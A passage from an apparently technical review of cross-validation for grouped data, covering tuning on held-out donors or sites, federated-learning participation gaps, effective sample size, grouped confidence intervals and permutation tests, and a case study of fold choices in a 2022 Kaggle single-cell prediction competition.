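| MeNet (mixed effects, no adversary) | 0.923 | 0.517 |
| LMMNN (mixed effects, no adversary) | 0.938 | 0.534 |
| Adversary only | 0.823 | 0.652 |
| ARMED (mixed effects and adversary) | 0.900 | 0.645 |

Leaving out the conventional network, the models rank in almost the reverse order on unseen sites as on seen ones. A laboratory that tuned on random folds would have chosen LMMNN and done little better than chance at a new hospital. ARMED's AUC was 0.038 lower on seen sites and 0.111 higher on unseen ones. If AUC is treated as an average, the two models break even when about 26% of cases come from unseen sites.

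To make this problem severe, Nguyen and colleagues chose the 12 sites so that those with one make of scanner had a larger share of patients with the disease. That probably explains why LMMNN failed on new sites, although the theory of Zhang and colleagues favours mixed models there. The theory assumes group effects are unrelated to the features, but here the scanner changed the image and was also associated with the diagnosis.

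Two further data sets in the paper showed no such conflict. In one, the task was to predict which people with mild memory problems would develop Alzheimer's disease within two years. ARMED had the highest AUC on both the 20 seen sites (0.926) and the 34 unseen ones (0.837), compared with 0.884 and 0.806 for a conventional network. Part of its lead on seen sites may come from its site-specific intercepts, which had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of people at each site who developed the disease. Information about how common the disease is at a site helps only while the site keeps the same mix of patients.

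The other data set contained cell images grouped by day, with 13 days for training and 11 held out. ARMED reached 0.869 on seen days and 0.789 on unseen days, while the conventional network reached 0.817 and 0.773. The network with only an adversary performed worst in both data sets, on both seen and unseen groups. Removing group information is therefore not a safe default, even for new groups.

A score on seen groups alone can be hard to interpret. In *scMEDAL for the interpretable analysis of single-cell transcriptomics data*, Andrade, Nguyen and Montillo (2024) applied a similar design to brain cells from 31 donors, about half of them with autism. They balanced the five folds by donor, so every donor had cells in both the training and test sets. A classifier that used only the shared part got 52.4% of the diagnoses right, where guessing gives about 50%. Adding the donor-specific part raised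 this to 94.6%.

That part receives the donor's code as an input, so the classifier only has to memorise which donors have autism. The 94.6% applies to people whose diagnosis is already known, and a new patient would have no code. The 52.4% may be too low for new patients, because an adversary that removes all donor-specific signal can also remove signs of the disease. The gain in recognising cell types, from 66.9% to 73.7%, is more informative because it cannot come from memorised diagnoses.

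### Choosing settings on held-out groups

If the folds should imitate the intended use, an analyst who wants a model for new donors should tune on held-out donors. Researchers in domain generalisation have tested this advice. They train models on several domains, which are kinds of data such as photographs and sketches, and want the models to work on a domain absent from training. Domains are analogous to donors here.

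DomainBed, a 2021 benchmark by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, distinguishes three ways of choosing settings: testing them on held-out samples from the training domains, holding out each training domain in turn, and using the test domain itself as an "oracle". Most later work uses the first method. *HAROOD* (2025), a benchmark for recognising activities from body sensors, reports that this is common in its field and warns that such validation data may not represent the test domain. *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026) also uses the first method to select its models on five standard image datasets.

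Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tested whether validating on held-out domains leads to better settings. The selection rule was developed on two image benchmarks and fixed before it was tested on two new ones with 14 test domains in all. It takes 64 candidate settings for one network, keeps the 16 that score best on ordinary held-out samples, and picks the one whose mean score across held-out domains, minus the standard deviation, is highest. On the new benchmarks, its accuracy was 0.097 percentage points higher than that of ordinary validation, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. It was more accurate on five domains and less accurate on nine, with differences ranging from a gain of 2.7 points to a loss of 4.3.

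In an earlier experiment in the same paper, on product reviews, tuning on held-out domains did slightly worse, by 0.34 points, even though it trained three models per candidate and ordinary validation trained only one. Zaveri concludes that the gain is unproven, but notes that the interval does not show that the two methods are equivalent.

Other recent comparisons also found small differences. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) reviewed six searches over training settings. In five of them, the setting with the best validation score on familiar data was not the best on at least one unfamiliar test set, but it was only slightly worse. Averaged over the three unfamiliar sets of polyp images, the validated choice was the best of the four learning rates tried. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes,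 which resemble the missing blocks of the grid. Models that did well on familiar combinations tended to do badly on new ones. Even so, selecting by ordinary validation usually gave better models than selecting by validation on a held-out combination, although they were on average 9.26% less accurate than an oracle's choices.

These results are surprising given those from the Alzheimer's scans, which depended heavily on the choice of validation data. The difference may arise because choosing a model requires only ranking the candidates correctly. If shared groups inflate every candidate's score by the same amount, random folds still rank them correctly, and may do so with less noise than an average over three held-out domains. Zaveri's candidates were the same network with different learning rates, dropout and similar settings, so they probably differed little in how much they relied on the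 domain. The networks in the Alzheimer's study differed mainly in that respect. Neither study tested this explanation.

No general rule relates a model's scores on donors already seen to its scores on new ones. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (2025) notes that earlier studies found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on unfamiliar data were closely correlated in some cases, and uncorrelated or negatively correlated in others, so an analyst has to measure both for the models at hand.

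*Moment Alignment* (2025) defends selecting models on the test domain, arguing that practitioners are unlikely to deploy a model without first checking it on a little data from where they will use it. That is reasonable for a clinic with some labelled data from its own patients, but *HAROOD* objects that it makes the score optimistic. The clinic can avoid this by choosing the model on some of those patients and scoring it on others.

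Holding out groups does not remove every mismatch between the training data and the data a model will meet in use. In *Clustered random forests with correlated data for optimal estimation and inference*, Young and Bühlmann (2026) studied forests that weight samples to account for similarity within groups. They showed that the best weights depend on the feature values the model will meet in use, and that weights tuned by cross-validation can be arbitrarily bad if those values differ from the training data. They recommend tuning the weights for feature values the user specifies. A clinic could use its own patients' measurements, without any outcomes.

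### The participation gap in federated learning

Federated learning trains one model on data that stay on many separate devices or in many hospitals, called clients. Clients correspond to donors here, and most clients of a large service may never take part in training. Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021), in *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, proposed a three-way split to measure performance on both seen and unseen clients. They hold out some clients entirely, for example 20%, and then some of the data of each remaining client. The participation gap is the difference between a model's score on the held-out data of participating clients and its score on the clients held out entirely.

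| Task | New data from participating clients (%) | Other clients (%) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.6 | 98.9 | 0.7 |
| Handwritten digits and letters | 86.3 | 85.4 | 0.9 |
| Images in 10 classes | 83.3 | 81.6 | 1.7 |
| Images in 100 classes | 57.2 | 54.2 | 3.0 |
| Next character, Shakespeare | 56.5 | 56.2 | 0.3 |
| Next word, Stack Overflow | 25.5 | 25.2 | 0.3 |

These gaps are far smaller than those in the diagnostic tasks with brain recordings, because each client's samples have many different labels, as each person's did in the fist-movement task. But on the two text tasks the gap grew as training went on, which Yuan and colleagues interpreted as overfitting to the participating clients. A developer who decides when to stop training by looking only at participating clients would miss this.

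Training on more clients improved accuracy on the clients left out and tended to narrow the gap between the two groups. In one experiment on handwritten digits, the researchers spread a fixed amount of training data over different numbers of clients, from 5% of them with 128 samples each to 80% with 8 samples each. Spreading the data more widely raised accuracy for both groups, so recruiting more donors may avoid the trade-off between known and new donors that can arise when choosing a model.

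*Generalization in Federated Learning* (2025) writes a model's total shortfall as the participation gap plus the gap between new and old data from the same clients, and derives bounds on both. *A Hierarchical Sampling Framework for bounding the Generalization Error of Federated Learning* (2026) also proves bounds on each. Methods that adapt the model to each client can widen the participation gap. *pMixFed* (2025) reports that two such methods, FedAlt and FedSim, did poorly on clients who had never taken part. Its own method also lost accuracy when only 10% of clients took part in training, and improved as more did.

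### Which folds to tune on

If a model will be used only on donors in its training data, the analyst should tune it on held-out samples from those donors, taken from later days if that is when the model will run. Folds by donor would discard useful settings and could not tune the penalty on donor effects.

For a model meant only for new donors, folds by donor are the safer choice, although the evidence that they find better settings is mixed. In Zaveri's tests the average difference was close to zero, and the main drawback was extra computation. In the Alzheimer's scans, choosing by performance at sites already seen would have lowered the AUC at new hospitals from 0.652 to 0.534. The risk of a bad choice is greatest when some candidate models can use a donor's identity and others cannot, for instance when the analyst is deciding whether to include donor averages or a feature that barely changes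 within a person.

When both kinds of donor will turn up, the three-way split of Yuan and colleagues gives both scores from one fit. Inside the outer training data of a nested grouped cross-validation, the analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Hold out a fifth of the donors, and a fifth of the samples of each remaining donor.
2. Fit every candidate on the rest and score it on the two held-out sets, which gives S for seen donors and U for unseen ones.
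3. Repeat with a different fifth of the donors until every donor has had a turn, and average S and U separately.
4. Choose the candidate with the highest value of (1 − q)S + qU, where q is the expected share of samples from new donors.
5. Score that candidate in both ways on outer data that played no part in the choice, and report the two scores with the value of q.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* also combines two validation scores, but gives the score on unfamiliar data very little weight, to avoid choosing models that underfit the familiar data. A weight based on the expected mix of donors is easier to justify, because a clinic can check q against its own records.

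If a clinic can measure a new donor before it needs a prediction, its validation should test that case by holding out whole donors, giving the model each donor's first visit, and scoring it on later visits. The number of visits then matters more than the number of cells, because all cells from one visit share that day's effect. Suppose each patient comes on a separate day and day effects have variance 1, as in the grid. The expected error on a cell from a later visit is 6 with no earlier visit and 3.33 after one visit with a single measured cell. Measuring thousands more cells at that visit would lower the error only to 2.8, and a second visit with as many cells would lower it to 2.44.

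## How precise an estimate from a few donors can be

A score on held-out donors can be nearly unbiased and still be far from the true error, because it depends on which donors are in the study. In the grid of four donors and four days, leave-one-donor-out has an expected squared error of 6.33, close to the 6 that the final model would have on a new donor. But if donor effects follow a normal distribution, the estimate has a standard deviation of 4.35 across studies, and measuring more cells would not lower it. With 20 donors the expected estimate is 5.2 with a standard deviation of 1.4, and with 100 donors it is 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.6. A random split of the 32,000 cells precisely estimates the error on donors already seen, giving 1 with a standard deviation below 0.01.

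### Effective sample size

The effective sample size is the number of independent samples that would estimate a mean as precisely as the grouped samples do. Suppose each donor contributes m samples, n in all, and the correlation between any two samples from one donor equals the ICC. The variance of the mean is then 1 + (m − 1)·ICC times what it would be for independent samples. This factor is the design effect from the survey data, and dividing by it gives

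effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)·ICC).

With an ICC of 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| Donors | Cells per donor | Total cells | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100 | 400 | 67 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 4,000 | 79 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80 |
| 8 | 5,000 | 40,000 | 159 |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 336 |

The effective sample size cannot exceed the number of donors divided by the intraclass correlation (ICC), so at an ICC of 0.05, four donors give at most 80. At the same ICC, twenty donors with 100 cells each give about four times the effective sample size of four donors with 5,000 cells each, with a tenth as many cells in total.

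The design effect is the right guide to precision, although it was a poor guide to leakage in the surveys of Karim and Hossain. Their school survey had a design effect of 18.4, so its 9,838 students give an estimate only about as precise as 535 independent students would.

When the mean is a model's average loss, the relevant ICC is that of the losses, which can differ from that of the outcome. For example, in the grid without day effects, a model that predicts the overall mean μ for every new donor makes much the same error on all of a donor's cells, and its squared errors have an ICC of 0.64. Four donors then provide no more information than about six independent cells, however many cells each donor gives.

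### Intervals for a finished model

For a finished model and a separate test set, the analyst can build an interval from the differences between donors. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, give a method for accuracy, F1 and similar scores. For accuracy it works like this:

1. Compute the accuracy over all test samples.
2. For each donor, subtract the number of correct predictions expected at that accuracy from the actual number.
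3. Square these differences, add them up and take the square root.
4. Divide by the total number of samples to get the standard error.

Suppose a model classifies 5,000 cells from each of four new donors and gets 70%, 80%, 85% and 65% of them right. Its mean accuracy is 75%, with a standard error of 4.0 percentage points. Treating the 20,000 cells as independent would give a standard error of 0.3 points.

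Hong and colleagues simulated test sets with 50 to 200 groups of 100 to 300 samples. When all samples in a group were equally correlated, 95% intervals that ignored the groups in many cases contained the true score only 20% to 40% of the time, while intervals that accounted for the groups contained it about 90% to 95% of the time. With 25 groups and unbalanced classes, coverage of the grouped intervals for F1 fell to about 86%, so they would be even less reliable with four donors.

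Hong and colleagues trained a small random forest on smartphone recordings of two people doing the six activities that Saeb and colleagues studied, then evaluated it on 25 others. They tested whether its macro-F1 of 0.774 beat a benchmark of 0.755. The standard error was 0.004 when they ignored the grouping by person and 0.020 when they accounted for it, which raised the p-value from below 0.001 to 0.181. A fivefold difference in standard error is a design effect of 25. With about 370 recordings per person, that corresponds to an ICC of roughly 0.07, so even a low ICC can change a conclusion.

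Hong and colleagues also calculated that, in their simulated setting, a study would need 71 groups of 100 samples to show with 80% power that a model with an F1 of about 0.82 beats a benchmark of 0.80.

### Testing whether a model beats chance

Cross-validation refits the model in every fold, and the analyst often tunes it or chooses among several models as well. An interval for a fixed model leaves all of this out. Alve (2026), in *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation*, simulated what follows when no real effect exists. Each simulated person contributed 8 to 30 samples with 12 features, and 42% of people carried the positive label. People differed with a standard deviation of 1.0 and samples from one person with 0.6, so the features had an ICC of about 0.74. A logistic classifier went through nested cross-validation grouped by person, and four tests then judged the same predictions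 at a nominal 5% level:

| Test | 20 people | 40 people | 80 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats every sample as independent | 70.0% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap that resamples samples | 67.5% | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Bootstrap that resamples people | 15.0% | 16.7% | 10.0% |
| Permutation of labels among people | 10.0% | 3.3% | 2.5% |

The percentages are false positive rates, each estimated from only 40 or 60 simulated studies. The permutation test gave false positives in four of 40 studies, a rate of 10% with an interval from 3% to 24%, so the ranking of the tests is more reliable than the exact rates.

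The average AUC stayed between 0.477 and 0.534, so the grouped folds had removed the inflation and the false positives came from the tests. Recruiting more people did not improve the tests that count samples, because the number of samples per person, and therefore the design effect, stayed the same. The bootstrap of people did much better but still understated the uncertainty. Alve attributes this to the fitting, since the bootstrap resamples finished predictions without retraining the model.

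The permutation test has less power than the bootstrap of people in small studies. With 20 people and a real shift of 0.6 in four features, it detected the effect in 25% of studies, against 37.5% for the bootstrap. With 80 people, the rates were 92.5% and 95%.

Its steps are as follows:

1. Write down the whole analysis, including how to make the folds, preprocess, tune, calibrate and choose among candidate models, and then freeze it.
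2. Run it on the real labels. Average the predictions for each donor's samples into one score per donor, and compute the AUC over donors.
3. Shuffle the labels among whole donors, as in the identity-confounding test of Chaibub Neto and colleagues, and run the whole analysis again from the beginning.
4. Repeat step 3 B times.
5. If b of the shuffled AUCs are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is (b + 1)/(B + 1).

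Baygin and colleagues give an example in which four of 999 shuffles reach the real score, giving a p-value of 0.005. The identity-confounding test examines a random split, whereas Alve's test starts from folds that already keep all of each donor's data together.

Alve ran a second simulation to see whether step 3 must repeat the choice of model. With 40 people, eight candidate models and no real effect, the test gave false positives in 6 of 25 studies (24%) when it reused the winning model for every shuffle, and in 1 of 25 (4%) when it repeated the search. Repeating the search raised the 95th percentile of the shuffled AUCs from 0.667 to 0.719, so an AUC of 0.70 on the real labels would look significant if the test reused the winning model, but not if it repeated the search.

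The size of that shift is puzzling, because a search confined to the training folds should leave the average shuffled AUC near 0.5, but it rose to 0.557. On real data the AUC rose by 0.044, and Alve could not rule out that part of the rise came from pooling predictions from different types of model chosen in different folds.

Stratified folds also depend on the labels. When Alve kept the original folds for every shuffle, the average shuffled AUC on one data set was 0.471, below the 0.5 expected by chance, which makes a real score look better than it is. Making new folds from each set of shuffled labels brought the average close to 0.5.

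### Two studies with many samples and few people

Alve applied the test to two public data sets on depression. In one, 55 people, 23 of them with depression, wore a wrist device that records movement. The AUC was 0.928, and none of 201 shuffles reached it (p = 0.005). In the other, phones recorded 38 students, seven of whom scored above a cutoff for depression. The AUC was 0.636, and 9 of 57 shuffles matched or beat it (p = 0.172). The evidence was weaker for the students, even though they supplied 1,938 samples and the wearers of the wrist device only 788.

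The result for the students also depended heavily on which students were in which fold. Over six divisions of the same 38 students, the median AUC was 0.712 and most values were between 0.62 and 0.80, so a study that used only one division could have reported any of these values.

The permutation test assumes that labels are exchangeable between donors, meaning that every assignment of the labels is equally likely if the model's features carry no information about the condition. Recruitment can break this assumption. If one hospital contributes most of the sick donors and its scanner leaves a mark on the images, a model that detects the scanner would score well on the real labels and poorly on labels shuffled across hospitals, so the result would look like an effect of the disease. Shuffling only within each hospital avoids this but leaves fewer arrangements. For example, shuffling within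 four matched pairs of one sick and one healthy donor allows only 16 arrangements, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.0625.

Alve checked one such threat in the wrist data, where five of the people with depression were in hospital and ward routine could have shaped their movements. Without them, the AUC was 0.927 and a new set of shuffles gave a p-value of 0.009. A permutation test cannot correct for choices an analyst made after seeing earlier results, because those choices are not part of the frozen analysis.

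### Scoring by cell or by donor

Evaluators can choose how much weight each donor gets in the score. Suppose one donor supplies 9,000 cells, which the model classifies with 95% accuracy, and three others supply 1,000 cells each, with 70% accuracy. Pooling all the cells gives 88.8%, and averaging the four donors' accuracies gives 76.3%. The pooled figure estimates accuracy on a random future cell, if future donors contribute cells as unevenly as these did. A clinic usually needs the average, which estimates accuracy on the cells of a random future donor.

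Pooling also changes which samples a ranking metric such as the AUC compares. A pooled AUC includes pairs from different donors, while an AUC within each donor compares only that donor's own samples. For example, two epilepsy patients might have equally long recordings, one with seizures in 80% of segments and the other in 20%. A model that gives every segment its patient's overall seizure rate would have a pooled AUC of 0.80, but an AUC of 0.5 within each patient, because its scores do not distinguish seizure segments from that patient's other segments.

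van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing discriminative ability of risk models in clustered data*, argue that the comparison within groups matters most when a model supports decisions inside a group, such as whom to treat at one hospital. The researchers behind *Transcriptome-informed multi-modal AI for predicting neoadjuvant therapy response from breast cancer biopsies* (2026) avoided a pooled AUC because it could reward a model for telling apart cohorts with different response rates. They computed one AUC per cohort, left out cohorts with fewer than 30 pairs of a responder and a non-responder, and combined the rest with a method that treats the cohort as the unit of replication.

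Large groups can still dominate an average over groups if it is weighted by size. *Health-System-Wide Mapping of Demographic Information in Routine Clinical Histopathology* (2026), for example, weights each cluster's AUC by its number of cases. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data* explains that the AUC tends to be lower in a group whose members are alike. A low AUC for one donor may therefore reflect how similar that donor's samples are.

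If each donor has a single diagnosis, an AUC can't be calculated within a donor, so it must rank either samples or donors. In Alve's wrist data, the AUC was 0.830 for single samples, each covering seven days, and 0.928 after averaging each person's predictions. Averaging cancels much of the variation between weeks. The higher figure suits a clinic that will have several weeks of recordings from each new patient, but it is too high for one that must decide after a single week.

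### Pooling after leave-one-out

Leave-one-donor-out can distort a pooled AUC even when every donor counts equally. With N donors, the share of ill donors in the training data is 1/(N − 1) lower when the held-out donor is ill than when that donor is healthy. Many models lean towards the average label of their training data, so they give ill donors slightly lower predictions. Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025) call this distributional bias in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, and the four-donor example in which a useless model had an AUC of 0 is an extreme case of it.

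A small difference in the predictions is enough to bias the AUC, because the AUC depends only on their order. Austin and colleagues generated data sets of at least 250 independent samples with random labels, and logistic regression under leave-one-out cross-validation had an average AUC of 0.23 instead of 0.5. Random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers scored 0.48, because their predictions lean less towards the average. Stronger penalties made the bias worse, lowering the AUC from 0.48 with the lightest penalty to 0 with the heaviest, so using these scores to choose a penalty favours one that is too weak.

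Their remedy is to remove one randomly chosen training sample with the opposite label to the held-out sample each time, which keeps the class shares constant. On random labels this brought the AUC back to 0.5. On 49 public data sets, cut to 50 samples each, it raised the median AUC of logistic regression from 0.74 to 0.81, and in four published medical analyses it raised the AUC by 0.005 to 0.021. If each donor has one diagnosis, the analyst should remove a whole donor with the opposite diagnosis, which leaves two for training when there are four donors.

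Comparing donors only within the same fold also avoids the problem, but *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) shows that this adds noise, because the score then depends on which cases and controls share a fold. Holding out every pair of one case and one control removes that noise, but it would take 736 fits for the 23 ill and 32 healthy people in the wrist data.

### Tests on fold scores

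Many researchers compute one score per fold and run a t-test as if the scores were independent. Under five-fold cross-validation any two training sets share three quarters of their data, so the scores tend to rise and fall together. Suppose K fold scores each have variance σ² and any two have correlation r. The variance of their mean is

σ²(1 + (K − 1)r) / K,

but the estimate in the t-test averages only σ²(1 − r)/K, which is too small whenever r is positive.

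In 2003, Claude Nadeau and Yoshua Bengio proposed a correction that replaces the factor 1/K in the variance of the mean score with 1/K + n_test/n_train, where n_test and n_train are the sizes of the test and training sets. If leave-one-donor-out gives accuracies of 70%, 80%, 85% and 65%, the ordinary 95% interval runs from 60% to 90% and the corrected one from 53% to 97%. Repeating the folds makes the ordinary test far worse, because it counts every repetition as new evidence. According to *The Variance Brain Foundation Models Forgot*, the corrected standard error is about 4.8 times the ordinary one with 20 repetitions of ten folds.

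The correction is only approximate. *Non-normal Limits and Joint Calibration of Cross-fitted Heterogeneity Tests* (2026) shows that for one run of K folds, it is exactly right on average only if r, the correlation between fold errors, equals 1/K. In the grid, leave-one-donor-out gives a correlation of 1/9, so the ordinary test understates the variance by a third and the corrected one overstates it by 56%. The analyst cannot fix this by estimating r, because Bengio and Yves Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance of k-fold cross-validation is unbiased for all distributions.

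The choice of method can change a conclusion. In the Parkinson's voice recordings, the interval for the gap excluded zero for the pooled scores but not for the average fold scores. Datta and Miranda Soberanis used the corrected variance for the fold scores. For the pooled scores they used a bootstrap that resamples people, which reuses stored predictions and so leaves out the variation from retraining, as in Alve's simulations.

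Averaging over many different divisions into folds does remove one source of noise. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, write the variance of an average over K random splits as

σ²/K + τ(K − 1)/K,

where σ² is now the variance of a single split's score and τ is the covariance between two splits. More splits shrink the first term, but the total never falls below τ, which reflects the limited data. Averaging over divisions would steady the AUC for the 38 students, but the study would still contain only seven with depression.

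### Few donors crossed with few days

All the intervals and tests above treat donors as independent, but they are not independent when they all share the same few days. In the grid, the average protein level over all 32,000 cells has a variance of about 1.25, with 4/4 from donors, 1/4 from days and almost none from noise. A single independent cell has a variance of 6, so the 32,000 cells estimate the average about as precisely as 6/1.25, or 4.8, independent cells would. Resampling donors captures only the variance from donors, because every resampled data set contains the same four days. The resulting interval applies to new donors on those days and is too narrow for new donors on new days.

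Two-way holdout gives 16 scores, one for each combination of test donor and test day. Scores that share a test donor or a test day are correlated through that donor or day. The correction of Nadeau and Bengio does not fit because it assumes a single correlation for all pairs of scores. A permutation test has too few arrangements, since two ill and two healthy donors allow only six ways to assign the labels. For an outcome that varies by day, four days have 24 possible orders, but neighbouring days resemble each other, so the days are not exchangeable.

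Hong and colleagues list three separate limits of their method. They point to corrections for studies with few groups, and to methods that handle several kinds of grouping for studies with crossed groups. They leave the third limit, the reuse of data in cross-validation, to future research. A study with four donors and four days has all three problems at once.

An analyst could instead estimate the donor and day variances and calculate the interval from a model. But with four normally distributed donors, the 95% interval for the donor variance runs from about a third of the estimate to 14 times it. The day variance is just as uncertain, and so is any effective sample size calculated from the two.

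## Donor folds and day folds in a single-cell competition

In 2022, entrants to a public competition had to choose between donor folds and day folds on data much like the invented grid. Open Problems in Single-Cell Analysis, a group that organises comparisons of methods for single-cell data, ran it on Kaggle, a website for predictive modelling contests. Open Problems' *NeurIPS 2022* (2022) describes about 300,000 cells from four donors at five time points over ten days. They were blood stem and progenitor cells, which give rise to all other blood cells. Cellarity (2022), the company that generated the data, announced that entries would close on 15 November.

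### Two tasks and one metric

The laboratory measured each cell with one of two kits. The Multiome kit records which stretches of a cell's DNA are open for reading, along with its gene activity. The CITE-seq kit records gene activity and the amounts of proteins on the cell's surface. Each kit gave rise to one task:

| | Gene task (Multiome) | Protein task (CITE-seq) |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs per cell | 228,942 stretches of DNA | 22,050 genes |
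| Outcomes per cell | 23,418 genes | 140 proteins |
| Training cells | 105,942 | 70,988 |

Hoffer-Hawlik, Chappat and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Prediction of CITE-seq Protein Expression from scRNA-seq Data*, a course project at Columbia University, explain the metric. For each cell, Kaggle computed the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured values of all its outcomes, then averaged over cells:

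score = (1/n) Σ corr(yᵢ, ŷᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the full list of outcomes for cell i, such as its 140 protein levels, and ŷᵢ is the list of predictions.

A correlation within one cell ignores the level and scale of the predictions. If a donor's cells carry 20% more of every protein, a model that misses this gets the same score. A model can also score highly just by predicting each protein's usual abundance. Suppose that average levels have a variance of 4 across proteins, and that a cell's departures from those averages have a variance of 1. A model that predicts the average profile for every cell then has a correlation of about √(4/5), or 0.89, without using any gene measurements. Donor and day effects act on the departures from the average profile, so inflation that would be large in squared error can be small in this score.

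### What the two test sets measured

Kaggle splits a competition's test data in two. After each submission it shows the team a score on the public part, and it ranks the teams at the end by the private part. Artem Fedorov, in *kaggle-single-cell*, the write-up of an entry that won a bronze medal, sets out which cells went where:

| | Days in the training data | Later day |
|---|---|---|
| Three donors | Training data | Private test |
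| Fourth donor | Public test | Private test |

The public test therefore measured prediction for an unseen donor on seen days. The private test contained only cells from an unseen day, some from the three seen donors and some from the fourth. Hoffer-Hawlik and colleagues found that the cells were spread evenly across donors, so the fourth donor probably supplied about a quarter of the private set. Neither test included cells from a seen donor on a seen day, which is the case a random split measures.

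For the gene task, teams trained on days 2, 3, 4 and 7 and predicted day 10. For the protein task, they trained on days 2, 3 and 4 and predicted day 7. In both tasks, the test day was three days after the last training day.

The later day was only partly hidden, because teams received the inputs of every test cell. For the protein task, they also had gene activity from the three known donors on day 7, since the gene task's training data included that day. Granados, Tong and colleagues report in *Predict Modality*, the organisers' later benchmark, that the winning method used a correction based on batch medians. Like any batch correction, it needs a full batch of new cells before the model can predict anything.

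During the competition, the public score rewarded models that worked on a new donor, while the final ranking depended mostly on a new day. In the grid, the expected error is 6.33 for an unseen donor on a seen day. For a private set with a quarter of its cells from the unseen donor, it would be 0.75 × 2.33 + 0.25 × 7.67, or 3.67, so the public test would look harder. In the competition, however, the private test looked harder, with top scores of 0.816 on the public test and 0.776 on the private one, according to Hoffer-Hawlik and colleagues. A jump of three days may have been harder than a change of donor. But cells also grow more varied as they mature, the two sets may have mixed the tasks in different proportions, and teams had spent weeks adapting to the public score, so the drop of 0.040 can't be attributed to any one of these causes.

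### Fedorov's three choices

Fedorov joined about a month after the launch and used gradient-boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. At first he held out either one donor or one day at a time. This was sensible, since the donor folds imitated the public test and the day folds imitated most of the private one, but neither imitated the unseen donor on the unseen day. Holding out a donor and a day together would have done so, but in the protein task it would have left only four of the nine donor-day blocks for training.

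Fedorov then noticed that one of the four donors was a woman. Her cells were in the training data, and the fourth donor, who appeared only in the test data, was a man. Another participant's notes, *singlecell kaggle*, also record one female donor. Fedorov writes that his results were "so much worse" when he held her out than when he held out either of the two men in the training data. He stopped using her as a test fold, kept her cells in training, and continued to hold out the two men and the days.

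Dropping the fold that held out the woman was a good decision for the competition, because the final model would train on two men and a woman and be tested on a man. Holding out either man resembles that situation, since the training set still contains a man and a woman, whereas holding out the woman tests the model on a sex absent from its training data. Dropping her fold is a crude form of the reweighting that Brenning and Suesse used to match test points to a map.

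The same choice would be a mistake in a study whose results are meant to apply to new donors in general. About half of them would be women, and Fedorov's two remaining donor folds, both men, would leave out that harder half. The woman's fold was also the only evidence of what happens when a whole kind of donor is missing from training. It cannot show that her sex made the fold harder to predict, because she also differs from the two men in age, genes and sample handling.

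A few days before the deadline, Fedorov was running out of his Kaggle computing quota and kept only the day folds, because the private test came entirely from an unseen day. If he could run only one kind of fold, this was the right choice, since day folds match the prediction target for about three quarters of the private cells, but they don't measure performance on the remaining quarter.

The day folds also differed from the private test in forecast horizon. In the protein task, holding out day 3 tests interpolation, and holding out day 4 tests a one-day forecast, whereas the private test required a three-day forecast. If day effects drift in independent steps of variance 1, as in the earlier example, the expected squared error is 2 for a one-day forecast and 4 for a three-day forecast. The gene task allowed a much better fold, training on days 2 to 4 and testing on day 7, because this is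 a three-day forecast like the final prediction of day 10 from day 7.

Fedorov ranked fairly low on the public leaderboard and rose once Kaggle published the private scores. He credits the rise to making few submissions and trusting cross-validation. Features he computed from the raw data appeared important in the model but did not improve his cross-validated score. When he used them in a submission anyway, his public score fell, which supports his trust in cross-validation.

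His rise is still weak evidence for day folds in particular. He used them alone only in the last few days, after choosing most of his features with a mixture of donor and day folds. In the same days he also gave the outcomes that were hard to predict more protection against overfitting, which he says raised his final score significantly. He had sorted the outcomes into three groups by how well he could predict them, since the correlation was about 0.87 for the best protein and 0.1 for the worst.

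Large changes in rank were also to be expected when the two leaderboards measured different targets. The closing workshop, NeurIPS's *Multimodal Single-Cell Integration Across Time, Individuals, and Batches*, scheduled two talks for "Top Shake-up" teams, Kaggle's term for teams whose rank changed greatly between the public and private leaderboards. A team that had tuned only for the public test would tend to fall, and others would rise past it whatever folds they had used.

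### Donor folds in fourth place

The fourth-place team kept donor folds for the protein task. It held out each of the three training donors in turn, and its best model, which combined the predictions of several others, had these correlations:

| Held-out donor (code) | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 32606 | 0.8990 |
| 13176 | 0.8964 |
| 31800 | 0.8949 |

The team scored 0.813 on the public test and 0.773 on the private one. The folds covered only the easier task, while the leaderboard combined both, so the drop from 0.90 to 0.81 doesn't show that the 0.90 was inflated. In a test described below, a linear model had a correlation of 0.64 on the gene task. The equal-weight average of 0.64 and 0.90 is 0.77, so combining the tasks could produce a drop of this size without any leakage. The donor folds also had no leakage through shared donors.

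The fourth-place entry used folds that left every day in training, which also suggests that day folds were not essential for a high rank. When used to choose between models, as in Zaveri's comparison of validation methods, donor folds and day folds may often have led to the same choice.

The small spread between donors seems to contradict Fedorov, because the woman must be one of the three donors in the table and the gap between the best and worst is only 0.004. *KERAS for single cell Multiome*, a notebook that trains a neural network on the competition's data, also shows little difference between donors on the gene task, with correlations of 0.955, 0.957 and 0.956 for the three held-out donors. These correlations are inflated because the notebook compresses the gene activity of all three donors into 512 components before making the folds, correlates predictions with components instead of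 genes, and uses the held-out donor to decide when to stop training. Its public score was 0.81.

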